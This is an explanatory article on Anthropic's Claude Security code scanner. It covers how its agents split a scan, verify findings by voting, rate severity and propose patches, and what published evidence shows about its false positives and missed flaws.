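A pattern rule has nothing to match here, and even an analyzer with taint tracking could miss the flaw. If it were checking for SQL injection, it would follow the invoice number from the address bar to the database, find the question mark placeholder in the query, and correctly report no injection.

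A programmer could write a rule that flags any page that loads a record by number without checking its owner, but it would also flag the shop's product pages unless someone specified which records are private. When a visitor requests product 77, the program loads and displays it without checking for an owner. This is harmless because products are public.

A model can often infer from the rest of the code that invoices are private. The invoice table probably has a column that names the customer, and another function might list "my invoices" by selecting only those that belong to the logged-in user. Claude could then look for an ownership check along the whole path from the address bar to the finished page. It would find a login check in the first file but no ownership check in any of the three.

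The check might still exist somewhere else. Some databases can enforce such limits, and some companies run a separate gateway that inspects each request before it reaches the program. If the gateway's code is in a repository that the team has not connected, Claude could report a flaw that attackers can't exploit. This is one reason to add repositories for context only.

Anthropic's October help page gave nearly the same flaw, in which a request for order 123 returns someone else's order, as an example of what Claude Security looks for. Anthropic grouped it with other access checks that were missing or could be bypassed. Other groups included injection, unsafe file paths and network requests, memory errors, weak cryptography, and programs that build objects from untrusted data.

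Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 looked at earlier fixes to find similar bugs that nobody had corrected. The current service can also read a repository's history. If a developer added a missing ownership check to a shop's order page last year, Claude could look for the same omission on the invoice page.

Anthropic contrasts this with fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs to see what breaks. Fuzzing is good at finding inputs that crash a program. But the invoice page returns a correct invoice to the wrong person without crashing, so a fuzzer that detects crashes would miss the flaw.

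Some customers report that Claude Security finds such flaws. Nathan Hunstad, director of security at the compliance company Vanta, said it found several logic flaws "that none of our other tools had caught", according to Pogorelec. His remark suggests that reading across files helps, but it doesn't show how often Claude finds such flaws or how many it misses.

### How the plugin divides up a scan

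The Claude Security plugin uses many agents, each of which is a separate session of a Claude model with its own instructions and tools. By default, a scan of a whole repository has four stages, according to Anthropic's current documentation:

1. Agents map the architecture, meaning the program's main parts and how they fit together.
2. Other agents hunt for vulnerabilities in those parts.
3. Independent agents review each suspected vulnerability.
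4. The plugin writes a report of the findings that passed the review.

An agent can read only a limited amount of text at once, and it may become less thorough as that text grows. Dividing the work lets each agent concentrate on one part of the program. The map helps the plugin divide a large program sensibly and lowers the risk that the agents all read the same prominent files and miss the obscure ones.

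The plugin's public source code gives more detail than the documentation. Oleksii Nikiforov, a developer who read it in July for nikiforovall.blog (2026), found seven types of agent with different tools. The cartographer, which draws the map, could only search and read files and ran at medium reasoning effort. The researchers, which look for flaws, ran at a much higher effort and could also send a read-only explorer to look things up elsewhere in the repository.

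The researchers had access to a command line, so they could have run the program they were studying, but their instructions forbade it. They were supposed to find flaws only by reading the code. Reading is enough in the invoice example, but flaws that depend on timing or on the exact behavior of outside software are harder to confirm without running anything.

In the July version, the plugin divided the repository into components and searched each one separately for four categories of flaw: injection and other dangerous input, login and access, memory errors, and cryptography and exposed secrets. It skipped memory errors in components written entirely in languages that prevent them, such as Python, so a Python program with ten components required 30 searches at medium effort. An additional sweep then looked for anything these searches had not covered.

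The researcher assigned to login and access in the shop's billing component would be most likely to notice the invoice flaw. It would start in the second file, find no ownership check, and then have to look in the other two files, which might belong to different components. The drawback of dividing the work is that an agent concentrating on one component has to recognize when the answer is in another.

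The hosted service shares the plugin's technology but may work differently internally. Anthropic confirms that Claude, in the hosted service, drafts a threat model, traces data across files and repositories, and verifies findings in several stages. Anthropic doesn't say how many agents take part or how the service divides the code among them.

### Effort, change-only scans and coverage

Users of the plugin can choose how deep a scan goes, with medium effort as the default. Low effort gives a quick first look and skips the architecture map. High effort searches the same code more heavily. In July, it assigned two researchers to each square of the grid instead of one, so the ten-component Python program would have had 60 searches instead of 30. Every finding goes through the same independent verification at all three levels, so a low-effort report should contain fewer findings but not less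 reliable ones.

The plugin can also scan only the changes in a branch, a pull request or a single commit. Its research agents still read the rest of the repository for context, according to Anthropic's plugin page. They need that context because a small change can be dangerous for reasons that lie in another file. Suppose a developer deleted an ownership check from the shop's billing code while tidying up. The list of changes would show one deleted line, and an agent would have to read the first file to learn that customers can request any invoice number.

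A change-only scan reads only committed edits, so a developer who hasn't committed a fix will get results for the old code. A full scan reads the files as they are, including uncommitted edits. A separate setting for important changes assigns more agents than ordinary high effort does, at several times the cost, and its report also lists vulnerabilities that are older than the change.

For large repositories, Anthropic recommends scanning one area at a time, such as the login code. Each report's coverage section states what the scan did and did not examine. In July, the plugin had to scan each top-level folder or give a reason for skipping it. The plugin also records the commit it scanned, the effort level, whether there were uncommitted changes and how thoroughly it verified the results. The July version of Anthropic's *Scan your codebase for vulnerabilities* recommended using this record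 to match each report to the exact code and settings it covered.

The coverage section deserves as much attention as the findings. A manager who sees a report with no findings might conclude that a shop's software is safe, even if the scan examined only the login code and never opened the billing folder. The coverage section can show that an agent examined a file, but not whether the agent understood it.

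Users can give the plugin facts about their system by typing notes or naming up to ten files. The scan also uses information in a project's README file about trusted users and intended behavior. Anthropic warns that a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability. For example, the shop might have written in its README that only employees can log in, then later given customers accounts. A scan that relied on the outdated sentence might treat the invoice page as an internal tool and dismiss the flaw.

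### Why two scans of the same code can differ

Two scans of identical code can return different findings. Anthropic calls the scans "stochastic by design", meaning they involve chance. Claude chooses what to read next and what to investigate during the scan, rather than applying fixed rules.

Scans of the same code can differ because of how language models produce text. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word or fragment, and the software usually picks among the likely ones at random. One agent might therefore open the billing file first, while the same agent in another run opens the login file. Whatever it reads first influences what it suspects and where it looks next. In a scan with dozens of agents, these small differences add up. The agents that verify findings vary too, so a borderline finding can pass in one scan and fail in the next.

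The model can also change partway through a scan. If the plugin runs on a Fable model, that model's cyber safeguards may flag some of the scan's requests, which Claude Code then normally repeats on an Opus model. Two scans with the same settings could therefore use different models for the same file.

Suppose that a single scan has a 70% chance of finding a particular flaw. If the shop's code contains ten such flaws, and the scan finds or misses each one independently, it will find all ten only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). These figures are invented, because Anthropic's documentation does not state how much its scans vary.

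Repeating a scan reduces the chance of missing a flaw. If each scan has a 70% chance of finding it, three independent scans would all miss it only 2.7% of the time. Anthropic recommends choosing high effort, scanning a second time, or both when a scan of a large repository finds less than expected. But repeated scans are not fully independent, because they use the same model and instructions. If the model can't identify why a piece of code is dangerous, it will probably miss the flaw every time. Even three independent scans would miss a flaw 73% of the time if each had only a 10% chance of finding it.

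A clean scan is weak evidence that code is safe. It means that one run, over the code it covered, produced no finding that survived verification. A flaw could remain because no agent looked in the right place, the threat model contained an error, or the verifiers rejected a real finding. According to the post on nikiforovall.blog, this kind of filtering gives up some true findings so that people will read the report.

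This matters most to people who use a scan as a pass or fail test, such as a company that requires a clean scan before each release or a customer who asks for one before signing a contract. If a developer can repeat a failed scan until it passes, the test will eventually let through a flaw that an earlier run found. A better rule is to keep every finding from every run until a person has dealt with it. If a finding is missing from the second report, someone should check whether the code has changed, because the flaw may still be there.

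Continuous scanning makes Claude less likely to miss a flaw in code that changes often, because it has several chances to find it. Claude rescans unchanged code mainly when it chooses a full scan. If a company's billing code has been stable for years, the baseline scan may be the only thorough scan of that code for some time.

### Reducing what attackers can reach

One response to flaws that scans miss is to make them harder to reach. In *Using Claude to reduce the attack surface of code*, Rohlf (2026) describes how Anthropic uses its models to map a program's attack surface, the part an attacker can interact with, and then remove or restrict whatever a particular installation doesn't need. Rohlf argues that closing off unnecessary code makes all the unknown vulnerabilities in it less severe, whereas fixing one vulnerability reveals nothing about those that remain.

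The argument is sound for unused code, but it doesn't help with code that customers have to reach, such as the shop's invoice page. Attack-surface analysis therefore complements a scan but, according to Anthropic's documentation, doesn't replace one.

The plugin has a separate command for this analysis. It looks for code that the default settings expose even though no default feature uses it, sensitive code that runs before a visitor logs in or takes any action, and combinations of options that silently turn off a security feature.

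Anthropic's study, published on October 20, looked for the same three things in 25 widely used open-source projects. Claude reported 493 issues in more than five million lines of code. *Claude flagged 493 issues reducing the attack surface of OSS code* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude listed over 17,000 configuration options, of which 3,842 affected a security control. Claude also found 162 risky combinations that the software accepted without an error or warning. In 94 of them, one setting silently switched off a protection.

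One conflict between two settings had existed for 21 years. The first setting let an administrator require every client to prove its identity with a certificate. The second was supposed only to delay that check, but it turned the check off, so the server accepted anyone.

Four unrelated projects shared another problem. An administrator could block a computer by name, but the server needed a separate lookup to learn a connecting computer's name. If the lookup was off, the server compared the blocked name with a numerical address, found no match and let the computer in. As with the invoice page, the danger came from combining parts that were each reasonable alone.

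The 493 issues are not necessarily vulnerabilities. All 11 projects that were meant to require a login had some code that outsiders could reach without one. But these findings were not immediately exploitable on their own, according to *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (Pogorelec, 2026). An attacker would still need a flaw in the exposed code.

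The study also shows why people should check the proposed changes. In OpenSSH, which administrators use to control computers remotely, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code that outsiders could reach before logging in. They could reach it even if an administrator had excluded the type of key it handled, because OpenSSH processed a key before checking whether it allowed the type. Anthropic supplied patches, and version 10.5 moved the check earlier. Claude then found two remaining gaps, one of which let a client misstate the type of its key. Anthropic tells users of the plugin to treat its findings and patches as untested until they have checked them.

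## How findings are checked and rated, and how often they are right

Before Claude Security reports a suspected flaw, Claude tries to disprove it. Claude then rates each remaining finding by the harm an attacker could do in the customer's own system. Anthropic has not published how often the service's findings are right or how many flaws it misses. The nearest evidence comes from open-source code, where security firms confirmed more than 90% of the Claude findings they reviewed as real vulnerabilities but rated many of them less serious than Claude had.

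### How Claude tries to disprove a finding

A search for flaws works best when it reports every suspected flaw, including unlikely ones, but developers want to see only the real ones. Anthropic's guide *Using LLMs to secure source code* (May 2026), republished by the site traeai, recommends using separate agents for finding possible flaws and verifying them. When Anthropic asked one agent to do both, it discarded real flaws that a separate verifier would have confirmed.

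The guide also recommends giving the verifier the written finding and the code but not the first agent's reasoning, because the verifier might simply agree with it. In the online shop, for example, the verifier would receive the claim that the invoice page never checks who owns an invoice. It would assume the claim was wrong and look for a check the first agent had missed, perhaps in the database.

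Anthropic's help page for the hosted service mentions "multi-stage verification", and its product page says that every finding passes "adversarial verification" before it reaches the customer. Neither page gives the number of stages or the share of candidate findings that Claude rejects.

More is public about the plugin. In the July version that nikiforovall.blog examined, three verifiers judged each candidate finding. One considered whether an attacker could reach the code, another what harm would follow, and the third whether existing defenses would stop the attack. They voted without seeing each other's votes. Each began by assuming the finding was false and could vote to keep it only after tracing a complete attack path, with a file and line number for each step.

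An ordinary program, not a model, counted the votes and kept a finding if at least two of the three verifiers confirmed it. But if any verifier failed to return a vote, the program dropped the finding, even when the other two had confirmed it. The verifiers also had instructions not to reject a real flaw because of a defense they had only imagined.

Claude Code's older `/security-review` command uses a simpler filter. A separate agent gives each candidate finding a confidence score, and the command drops everything below 8. That includes findings scored 7, which the scoring instructions describe as probably real.

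In July, the plugin's verifiers could only read code. Anthropic's experience suggests running an attack is a better check. According to Anthropic's guide, teams the company worked with roughly halved the share of findings that nobody could exploit by adding an adversarial verifier. When they also required the verifier to build a working demonstration of the attack, false positives fell close to zero.

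Demonstrating an attack requires a realistic test copy of the system, which many companies don't have, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that a finding is false. The fields that Anthropic lists for a Claude Security finding don't include a record of a successful attack. A finding is therefore a well-supported argument that customers still need to check.

### Why a good checker still passes false findings

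A checker that is right most of the time can still produce a report with many false findings, because most of the candidates it checks are false. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are real. If the checker keeps 90% of the real ones and rejects 95% of the false ones, the report will contain 90 real findings and 45 false ones.

Suppose a checker reviews 1,000 candidate findings, of which 100 are real flaws. If it passes 90 of the real flaws and 45 (5%) of the 900 false ones, the report has 135 findings, two thirds of them real. The checker has also discarded ten real flaws.

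The share of real findings depends heavily on how many of the candidates were real to begin with:

| Real flaws among 1,000 candidates | Real findings in the report | False findings in the report | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |

Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, compared this to a medical test for a very rare disease, where a patient who tests positive may have only a 1% chance of being ill. Simply asking a language model whether a vulnerability was real gave very high false-positive rates, so Dolan-Gavitt made the model supply evidence that ordinary software could check.

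A true-positive rate measured on one company's code may not hold for another's. If a company has already fixed most of its flaws, a larger share of the remaining suspected flaws will be false alarms, and the same checker will have a lower true-positive rate.

Voting can make checking much more accurate. If three checkers like the one above judged every candidate independently, and at least two had to call it real, they would keep about 97 of the 100 real flaws and pass only about 7 false findings. If all three had to call it real, they would pass almost no false findings but keep only 73 of the real flaws.

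Actual verifiers are less independent than this because they run on the same model. If all three misunderstood the same piece of code, their votes would provide no more evidence than one. Giving each verifier a different question, as the plugin did, should reduce the overlap in their errors.

A developer who investigates one of the 45 false findings discovers the mistake, but the ten lost flaws are harder to notice because they aren't in the report. Anthropic's help page doesn't describe any way for customers of the hosted service to see the candidates that Claude rejected.

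The search also misses some flaws before any checking begins. If the code in this example contained 150 real flaws and the search proposed only 100 of them, the 90 real flaws in the report would give a recall of 60%. The report's true-positive rate would still be 67%, so a customer can't work out one figure from the other.

### The four severity levels

Claude rates a flaw by how an attacker could exploit it in the particular system, so two flaws of the same type can get different ratings. Anthropic uses four levels:

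| Severity | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Network access, with no login, no action by a victim and no special conditions | Both read and change data |
| High | A login or a victim's action, or neither if the damage is only partial | Serious harm, such as reading data without being able to change it |
| Medium | One realistic precondition, such as a login | Limited harm, such as reading a little non-sensitive data |
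| Low | A login or a nearby position on the network, plus special conditions outside the attacker's control | Limited harm |

Suppose that the shop's search box still copies a visitor's text straight into a database command. The code is the same in every row below, but by Anthropic's criteria the rating would change with the facts in the threat model:

| Facts in the threat model | Likely rating |
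|---|---|
| Anyone on the internet can search, and an attacker could read and change customer records | Critical |
| Only customers who have logged in can search, and an attacker could still read and change records | High |
| Customers must log in, and an attacker could read only a few non-sensitive fields | Medium |
| The same limits apply, and the attack works only during a stock update that the attacker can't trigger | Low |
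| The text comes from a settings file that only trusted administrators can edit | Probably not a finding |

In a similar example from Yan, an agent found an SQL injection in an order service and rated both its impact and its likelihood as high. A human reviewer then added that a firewall blocked such attacks and that the service was never exposed to the internet. The likelihood rating fell to low, although the vulnerable line had not changed. The lower rating is right only while the firewall works and the service stays internal.

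Severity labels from different tools are not interchangeable, even when both are Anthropic's. The company's May guide suggests starting with a medium rating for a flaw that requires a login, but Claude Security rates an SQL injection behind a login as high if the attacker can read and change data. Claude Security has also added a critical level to its scale since May, when Classmethod found only three levels, with high at the top. A team that tracks its number of high findings may therefore see a drop that comes only from the new level.

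Anthropic warns in its guide that models tend to rate a flaw by its type, for instance by treating every SQL injection as critical. It recommends having the model first write down who can reach the code, what the attacker controls and which conditions must hold, and then choose a rating.

### The missing confidence rating

A severity rating doesn't measure how likely a finding is to be real. Earlier versions of Claude Security had a separate confidence rating for this, and Anthropic still described one on August 21, when it moved the scans to Mythos 5. The current list of fields doesn't include a confidence rating. The closest field is "Why Claude believes it", a written assessment of the attack, its preconditions and its impact.

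The plugin still reports confidence. According to Build Fast with AI's *Claude Security Plugin* (2026), a finding can have high confidence only if all three verifiers confirm it, and medium confidence at most if only two do.

A team might have two critical findings, one almost certainly real and one that Claude only narrowly decided to keep. Without the rating, the team would have to read both assessments to tell them apart.

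The loss may be smaller than it seems, because Anthropic never published how often findings at each confidence level proved real. Customers could not know whether 70% or 99% of "high" confidence findings were real.

### What a threat model can hide

A good threat model can prevent many false positives. According to Anthropic's guide, their most common cause is that the AI model lacks context about what the team trusts. For example, it might report that an attacker could change a settings file that only administrators can access.

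One team scanning a large project had a false-positive rate of 40%. Its findings were reproducible, and the agents had built working demonstrations of the attacks. But the developers who owned the code dismissed the findings because the project's threat model didn't cover such attacks. A security chief at another company complained that the model had "good context of the code, but not good context of us".

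A different team reported that 90% of findings were exploitable on systems with well-defined threat models. Yan suggested more than 75% as a practical target. Neither figure comes from a controlled comparison. Systems with good documentation may also have cleaner code or more attentive owners, so the threat model may not be the only reason for the high rate.

The same mechanism can hide real flaws. If a model wrongly treats a public service as internal, it will report too few flaws. Anthropic's warning to plugin users about wrong statements also applies to the hosted service.

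If a finding describes an impossible attack, a user can explain why in the project's chat and ask Claude to update the threat model. This saves the team from seeing similar false findings, but it also turns a remark about one finding into a rule for later scans.

For example, a developer at the shop might reject a finding about the refund page because "only our staff can open the administration pages". Claude adds this to the threat model. A year later, the shop lets an outside accounting firm use one of those pages. Unless someone corrects the threat model, Claude may underrate a serious flaw on that page or fail to report it.

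Dismissing the finding would have been safer, because that closes only that issue. A threat model is a better place for lasting facts about the whole system, and someone should review them whenever the system's users or network change.

The plugin can make wrong assumptions easier to notice. If a scan report exists when Claude drafts a threat model, Claude can also write a file that labels each finding's preconditions as met, not met or not shown in the sources it read. The team still has to check the preconditions in the last category.

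The plugin can also check a list of findings from another scanner. It puts the ones it rejects in a section called "Not validated", which Anthropic tells users to read themselves. The plugin is more likely to reject a real finding if the original list describes it in only a few words.

### What reviewers confirmed in Firefox and open-source code

The best-documented results come from Anthropic's own research projects with Claude models, not from Claude Security, which uses different instructions and scans customers' private code.

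| Result | Model | Code | Who judged the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 500 high-severity flaws (February 2026) | Opus 4.6 | Open-source libraries | Anthropic staff and outside researchers |
| 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity (March) | Opus 4.6 | Firefox | Mozilla |
| 1,587 of 1,752 findings real, or 90.6% (May) | Mythos Preview | Open-source projects | Six security firms and, in a few cases, Anthropic |
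| 6,009 of 6,376 findings real, or 94.2% (November) | Mythos Preview and other Claude models | Open-source projects | Security firms |

The February result, which Axios reported, shows that Opus 4.6 could find many unknown flaws with little prompting. It doesn't show how many of the model's findings were wrong, because people had removed the false ones before Anthropic announced the total. Checkmarx, which sells code scanners, quoted Anthropic as saying it had optimized the process to reduce false positives.

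Aikido, another security vendor, pointed out that the research had focused on a narrow class of flaws and needed extensive manual work. Some security practitioners doubted that all 500 flaws deserved the label "high-severity". Anthropic supplied both the count and the label, so the result is good evidence that the flaws existed but weaker evidence of how dangerous they were.

Mozilla's judgment of the Firefox findings is more independent, because Mozilla maintains the browser and assigned the severity ratings itself. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Opus 4.6 reported its first serious memory flaw after twenty minutes and scanned nearly 6,000 files in all. The 14 high-severity vulnerabilities equaled almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in Firefox in 2025.

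Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports in total, so about one in five led to a recognized vulnerability. This is not a fair measure of the model's accuracy, because Mozilla had asked for all the crashes in bulk, including those Anthropic had not checked for security implications. Some crashes are real bugs that an attacker can't use.

Firefox also suited the method because Opus 4.6 could run tests to see whether an input crashed the browser. Ben Asher and colleagues credit such automatic checks with helping it find the flaws. Crash tests don't reveal flaws like the one on the shop's invoice page, so the Firefox result may be a poor guide to how well Claude finds mistakes in access control or business logic. Many Claude Security customers will care most about those mistakes.

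Unlike the February and March results, the May sample gives a true-positive rate. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical severity. Reviewers reproduced and assessed 1,752 of these. They rejected 165, confirmed 493 as real but less severe, and confirmed 1,094 (62.4%) as both real and high or critical.

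About three in eight of the findings that Mythos Preview rated as urgent were therefore either false or less serious than rated. A list of only the urgent findings is still useful. In the studies of rule-based tools that *Memoir* cites, often more than half of the findings on real projects were false.

The current figures come from a public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) last updated on November 2. The 94.2% rate is higher than May's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the new figure covers findings of every severity, while the May sample covered only those the model had rated high or critical. Firms had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates. Anthropic sends the more serious ones for reporting first, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample of all candidates.

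The definition of "real" is also generous. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the rate includes flaws that had already been reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, some of which fall outside the project's threat model. The developers who dismissed 40% of their findings as outside their threat model counted them as false positives, but Anthropic's dashboard would probably count them as true positives.

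This difference helps explain why two companies described the same model so differently. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, and its team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers, according to Anthropic. The security company Tenable reported in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that only a fraction of the model's findings were "true exposures". Its 11 experts had applied a stricter test by asking whether an attacker could reach and exploit the flaw despite the defenses already in place.

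### Whether Claude overrates severity

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared Anthropic's claims with the company's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities and tools for deciding which to fix first, so it has a commercial interest in showing that raw AI findings need more work. But Garrity used Anthropic's published data, which anyone can check.

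In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) doubted the 91.4% true-positive rate that Anthropic then reported. The ledger listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Garrity also cited the curl case, in which only one of Mythos Preview's findings proved to be a vulnerability.

The comparison of fixed and withdrawn findings is weak evidence against the rate. The number of fixes depends on how quickly maintainers work, even when the flaws are real. Anthropic also withdraws an entry when the flaw was already known or when an edit to the details creates a new entry. Even if all 245 withdrawn findings were false, they would make up 9% of the 2,736 findings in the ledger. The curl case is a real failure, but it involves only five findings.

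Garrity's criticism of the record-keeping was stronger. Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings when the ledger showed 202 as fixed. In November, Anthropic lowered three of the dashboard's totals, mainly because it had found that many reported findings duplicated its own.

Garrity compared the severity ratings that Claude and the maintainers gave to the same findings. Claude rated 91.5% of them as high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity suspected that Claude was applying a generic standard without expert instructions.

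Anthropic reports much closer agreement between Claude and the security firms. Across 1,868 findings, the two chose the same severity level 88.0% of the time and were at most one level apart in 97.9% of cases. Agreement was lowest for findings Claude rated as critical, where the firms agreed on 170 of 302.

This sample probably makes Claude look better than the May sample did. Of the findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 96% at those levels, compared with 69% of the real ones in May. Claude may have improved, but this sample includes only findings in the ledger, and those that a firm has downgraded are less likely to be there because Anthropic gives priority to reporting serious flaws.

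Maintainers may also disagree with Claude when both have good reasons. Anthropic says maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have when it rates a finding. A Claude Security customer can supply such rules through the threat model. That should bring the ratings closer to the customer's own, but Anthropic has not published a test of this.

### How many flaws the models miss

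Reviewing a model's findings can't reveal what it missed. To measure recall, researchers need code whose flaws they already know.

The security company ZeroPath ran such a test on Opus 4.6, the predecessor of the model used when Claude Security's public beta launched. *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection* used 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities from real software. The model found 28.5% of them with the best of four combinations of prompts and tools. It also raised many false positives and gave inconsistent results between runs.

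This is within the range that Lipp and colleagues measured for rule-based C analyzers, which found 20% to 53% of the vulnerabilities in a different set of programs. But ZeroPath tested simple setups like those a developer might build in Claude Code. Claude Security adds a threat model, a search across many files and a separate verification stage, and it now uses a stronger model, so its recall could be much higher. ZeroPath also sells a system that combines models with other tools, so the result supports its own product.

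HackerOne, which runs programs that pay outside researchers for reporting flaws, tested the verification step. For each known vulnerability, it took the code from before and after the fix, gave the model a description of the flaw and asked whether the code was vulnerable. It found that Opus 4.7's precision was about 14 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6's, with roughly 3.5 times fewer false positives.

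This is relevant to the April version of Claude Security because Opus 4.7 ran its scans. But half of the code samples in the test were vulnerable, while a much smaller share of the suspected vulnerabilities from a typical search are real. As the example of 1,000 candidates shows, the same checker produces a less accurate report when a smaller share of the candidates are real.

HackerOne later tried a Mythos model on its own code and reported that it found more of the real vulnerabilities than earlier models had, with similar precision. HackerOne used two separate setups to make sure the setup hadn't caused the difference. Epoch AI had instead expected Mythos Preview's main practical advantage to be fewer false positives. HackerOne's result covers only one company's code, so it doesn't settle whether the August change of model gave Claude Security's customers longer lists of findings, more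 accurate ones, or both.

The best scores on CyberGym, a benchmark in which models reproduce known vulnerabilities, have risen from under 20% to over 85%. TechSpot reported scores of 66.6% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for Mythos Preview. These scores don't measure what share of the flaws in a codebase Claude can find, because reproducing a known flaw is closer to verification than to search.

A model's training data may also include some of the flaws it is tested on. Opus 4.6 reproduced many old Firefox vulnerabilities, but Ben Asher and colleagues were unsure how much to trust the result for this reason. This was partly why they then looked for new flaws in the current version of Firefox.

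### Outside tests of Claude Security

There is little independent evidence about the service itself. In Classmethod's May trial, the process worked from the first scan to the finished fix. But the tester had used Claude Code to write the practice application and its flaws, so the trial tested the scanner on the kind of mistakes a Claude model produces when asked for vulnerable code. The write-up gives neither a false-positive rate nor the share of planted flaws that the scan found.

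Older tests cover other products. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) examined two general-purpose coding agents months before Claude Security existed. Semgrep sells a rule-based analyzer that competes with such tools.

The ban on scanning other people's code makes public testing harder. Classmethod noted that it rules out OWASP Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable application used for training and to compare scanners. Researchers can write new test code, as Classmethod did, but the results are then hard to compare with those of other tools.

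Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticized Anthropic for providing no false-positive rates for Mythos Preview and no comparison with existing security tools, according to the institute. Anthropic has since published true-positive rates for its models' findings in open-source code. It has not published true-positive or false-positive rates for Claude Security.

Customers can roughly estimate the true-positive rate from their own results. A team can record its decision on every finding it reviews over several months, then divide the number of real findings by the total reviewed. Accepted risks count as real findings, not false positives, because they are real flaws that the company has decided not to fix.

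Recall takes more work to measure. The team can collect the vulnerabilities that other people discover after a scan, for instance in a penetration test, and check which of them Claude had already reported. If testers found 12 flaws in the scanned code and Claude had reported 9 of them, its recall on those flaws would be 75%. With so few flaws, its recall on all flaws of that kind could be anywhere from below 50% to above 90%. The calculation would also leave out flaws that both Claude and the testers missed.

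## From a finding to a fix

A Claude Security finding stays open until Claude or a person confirms the flaw is gone, or someone decides it doesn't need fixing. Claude can write the patch, but a person has to approve it. In the first three weeks of the public beta, customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities this way. Anthropic has not published the share of findings that customers fix. Its models have found tens of thousands of suspected flaws in open-source software, but maintainers have patched only a few hundred.

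### One finding, step by step

Suppose that a scan reports the flaw in the online shop's invoice page, which lets any logged-in customer read other customers' invoices. In the current service, the shop could handle the finding like this:

1. The finding appears as open. Someone on the security team reads it and assigns it to a developer who works on billing.
2. The developer clicks "Fix", which starts a Claude Code session for that one vulnerability. If the shop doesn't use Claude Code in the cloud, the developer copies a prompt into their own installation.
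3. Claude proposes a change to the code. The developer tests it, corrects it if necessary and opens a pull request.
4. A person reviews the pull request and merges it into the main code.
5. Claude sees that the code has changed, checks the finding again and marks it fixed if the flaw is gone.

The fourth step is the main safeguard. TNW (2026) also reported that a person must approve every patch, but the rule doesn't specify who. Unless the organization requires a second reviewer, the developer who asked Claude for the patch could also approve it.

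Administrators can limit who acts on findings. According to Anthropic's current help page, people with the View role can only read a project's findings. Those with the Triage role can also change a finding's status and start a fix, and those with the Full role can also control settings and access.

Anthropic has changed the second and third steps since the launch. In April, Claude wrote instructions for a patch. Anthropic later described a version in which Claude wrote the patch itself and put it on a branch ready for review. The current version gives written guidance with each finding and leaves the code change to the Claude Code session.

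### How the plugin reviews a patch

The Claude Security plugin has another AI agent check each patch before a person sees it. The user picks "Suggest patches" from a menu and chooses which findings to fix. According to Anthropic's documentation, one agent then drafts each patch in a temporary copy of the repository. A second agent runs the project's tests if it can and reads the change for new problems. It must vouch that the patch:

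- addresses its one finding;
- introduces no new vulnerability;
- leaves the program's behavior otherwise unchanged.

If the second agent can't vouch for all three, the plugin delivers a short note explaining why, and no patch. The invoice flaw shows why each condition matters:

| Possible patch for the invoice page | What a correct review would conclude |
|---|---|
| Stop printing the invoice number on the page | Reject, because a customer can still change the number in the address bar |
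| Check the owner by copying text from the visitor's request into the database command | Reject, because this could allow SQL injection |
| Show each invoice only to the customer who owns it | Reject if the shop's support staff use the same page, because they would lose access |
| Show each invoice only to its owner and to support staff | Accept |

The third patch would be the easiest to approve by mistake. It closes the hole, and the shop's tests would pass unless one of them checks that support staff can open an invoice. To catch the problem, the second agent would have to work out from the code that staff use the page. It may also share the first agent's misunderstandings, since both are Claude models. Anthropic has not published how often the second agent rejects a patch or how often an approved patch turns out to be wrong.

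The plugin saves each patch in a folder with a note explaining the change, and never applies it automatically. Anthropic recommends a separate pull request for each patch, so that people can review and test it on its own. It also warns that an agent can edit the user's own files by mistake, and advises checking for unexpected changes when the job ends.

Anthropic's help page for the hosted service does not describe a second agent that reviews patches. Customers using the service should therefore assume that their own reviewer is the only check on a patch, apart from whatever testing Claude does in the session.

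### What "fixed" means

Claude Security can mark a finding as fixed even if nobody used Claude to fix it. Pogorelec reports that the service checks open findings against code changes from any source. Users can also manually mark a finding as fixed. The finding's history records every change, and a separate field distinguishes findings that someone marked as fixed from those fixed by a merged pull request.

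Claude automatically re-checks a finding when the code it points to changes. If the shop blocked the invoice attack in a separate gateway, Claude might not re-check the finding, and someone would have to close it by hand.

A flaw may also remain exploitable after its finding is marked fixed. Anthropic's product page says that Claude marks a finding fixed "once the fix ships", but the service reads the repository, not the running website. If the shop merges the patch on Monday and updates its website on Friday, customers can read each other's invoices for four more days. A team that measures how quickly it fixes flaws should count the time until the website is updated.

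A fixed flaw can come back, for instance when a developer restores an old version of a file. In October, Anthropic's help page said that a finding marked fixed "reopens automatically" if Claude finds the issue again. The December page says that the flaw normally appears as a new finding, while the old one stays marked as fixed unless someone reopens it by hand or from the project's chat.

Anthropic doesn't explain the change. One advantage is that a new finding triggers the service's alerts, which Anthropic describes only for new findings. But the new finding doesn't carry the old one's history, so the developer who receives it may not learn that an earlier fix failed. A team that counts returning flaws now has to match the two findings itself. In either version, nobody learns that a flaw has returned until a later scan finds it again.

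### Dismissed findings

Claude matches new scan results to findings that someone has dismissed and keeps those issues closed, so the team doesn't have to reject the same false positive after every scan. A user can reopen a dismissed finding at any time.

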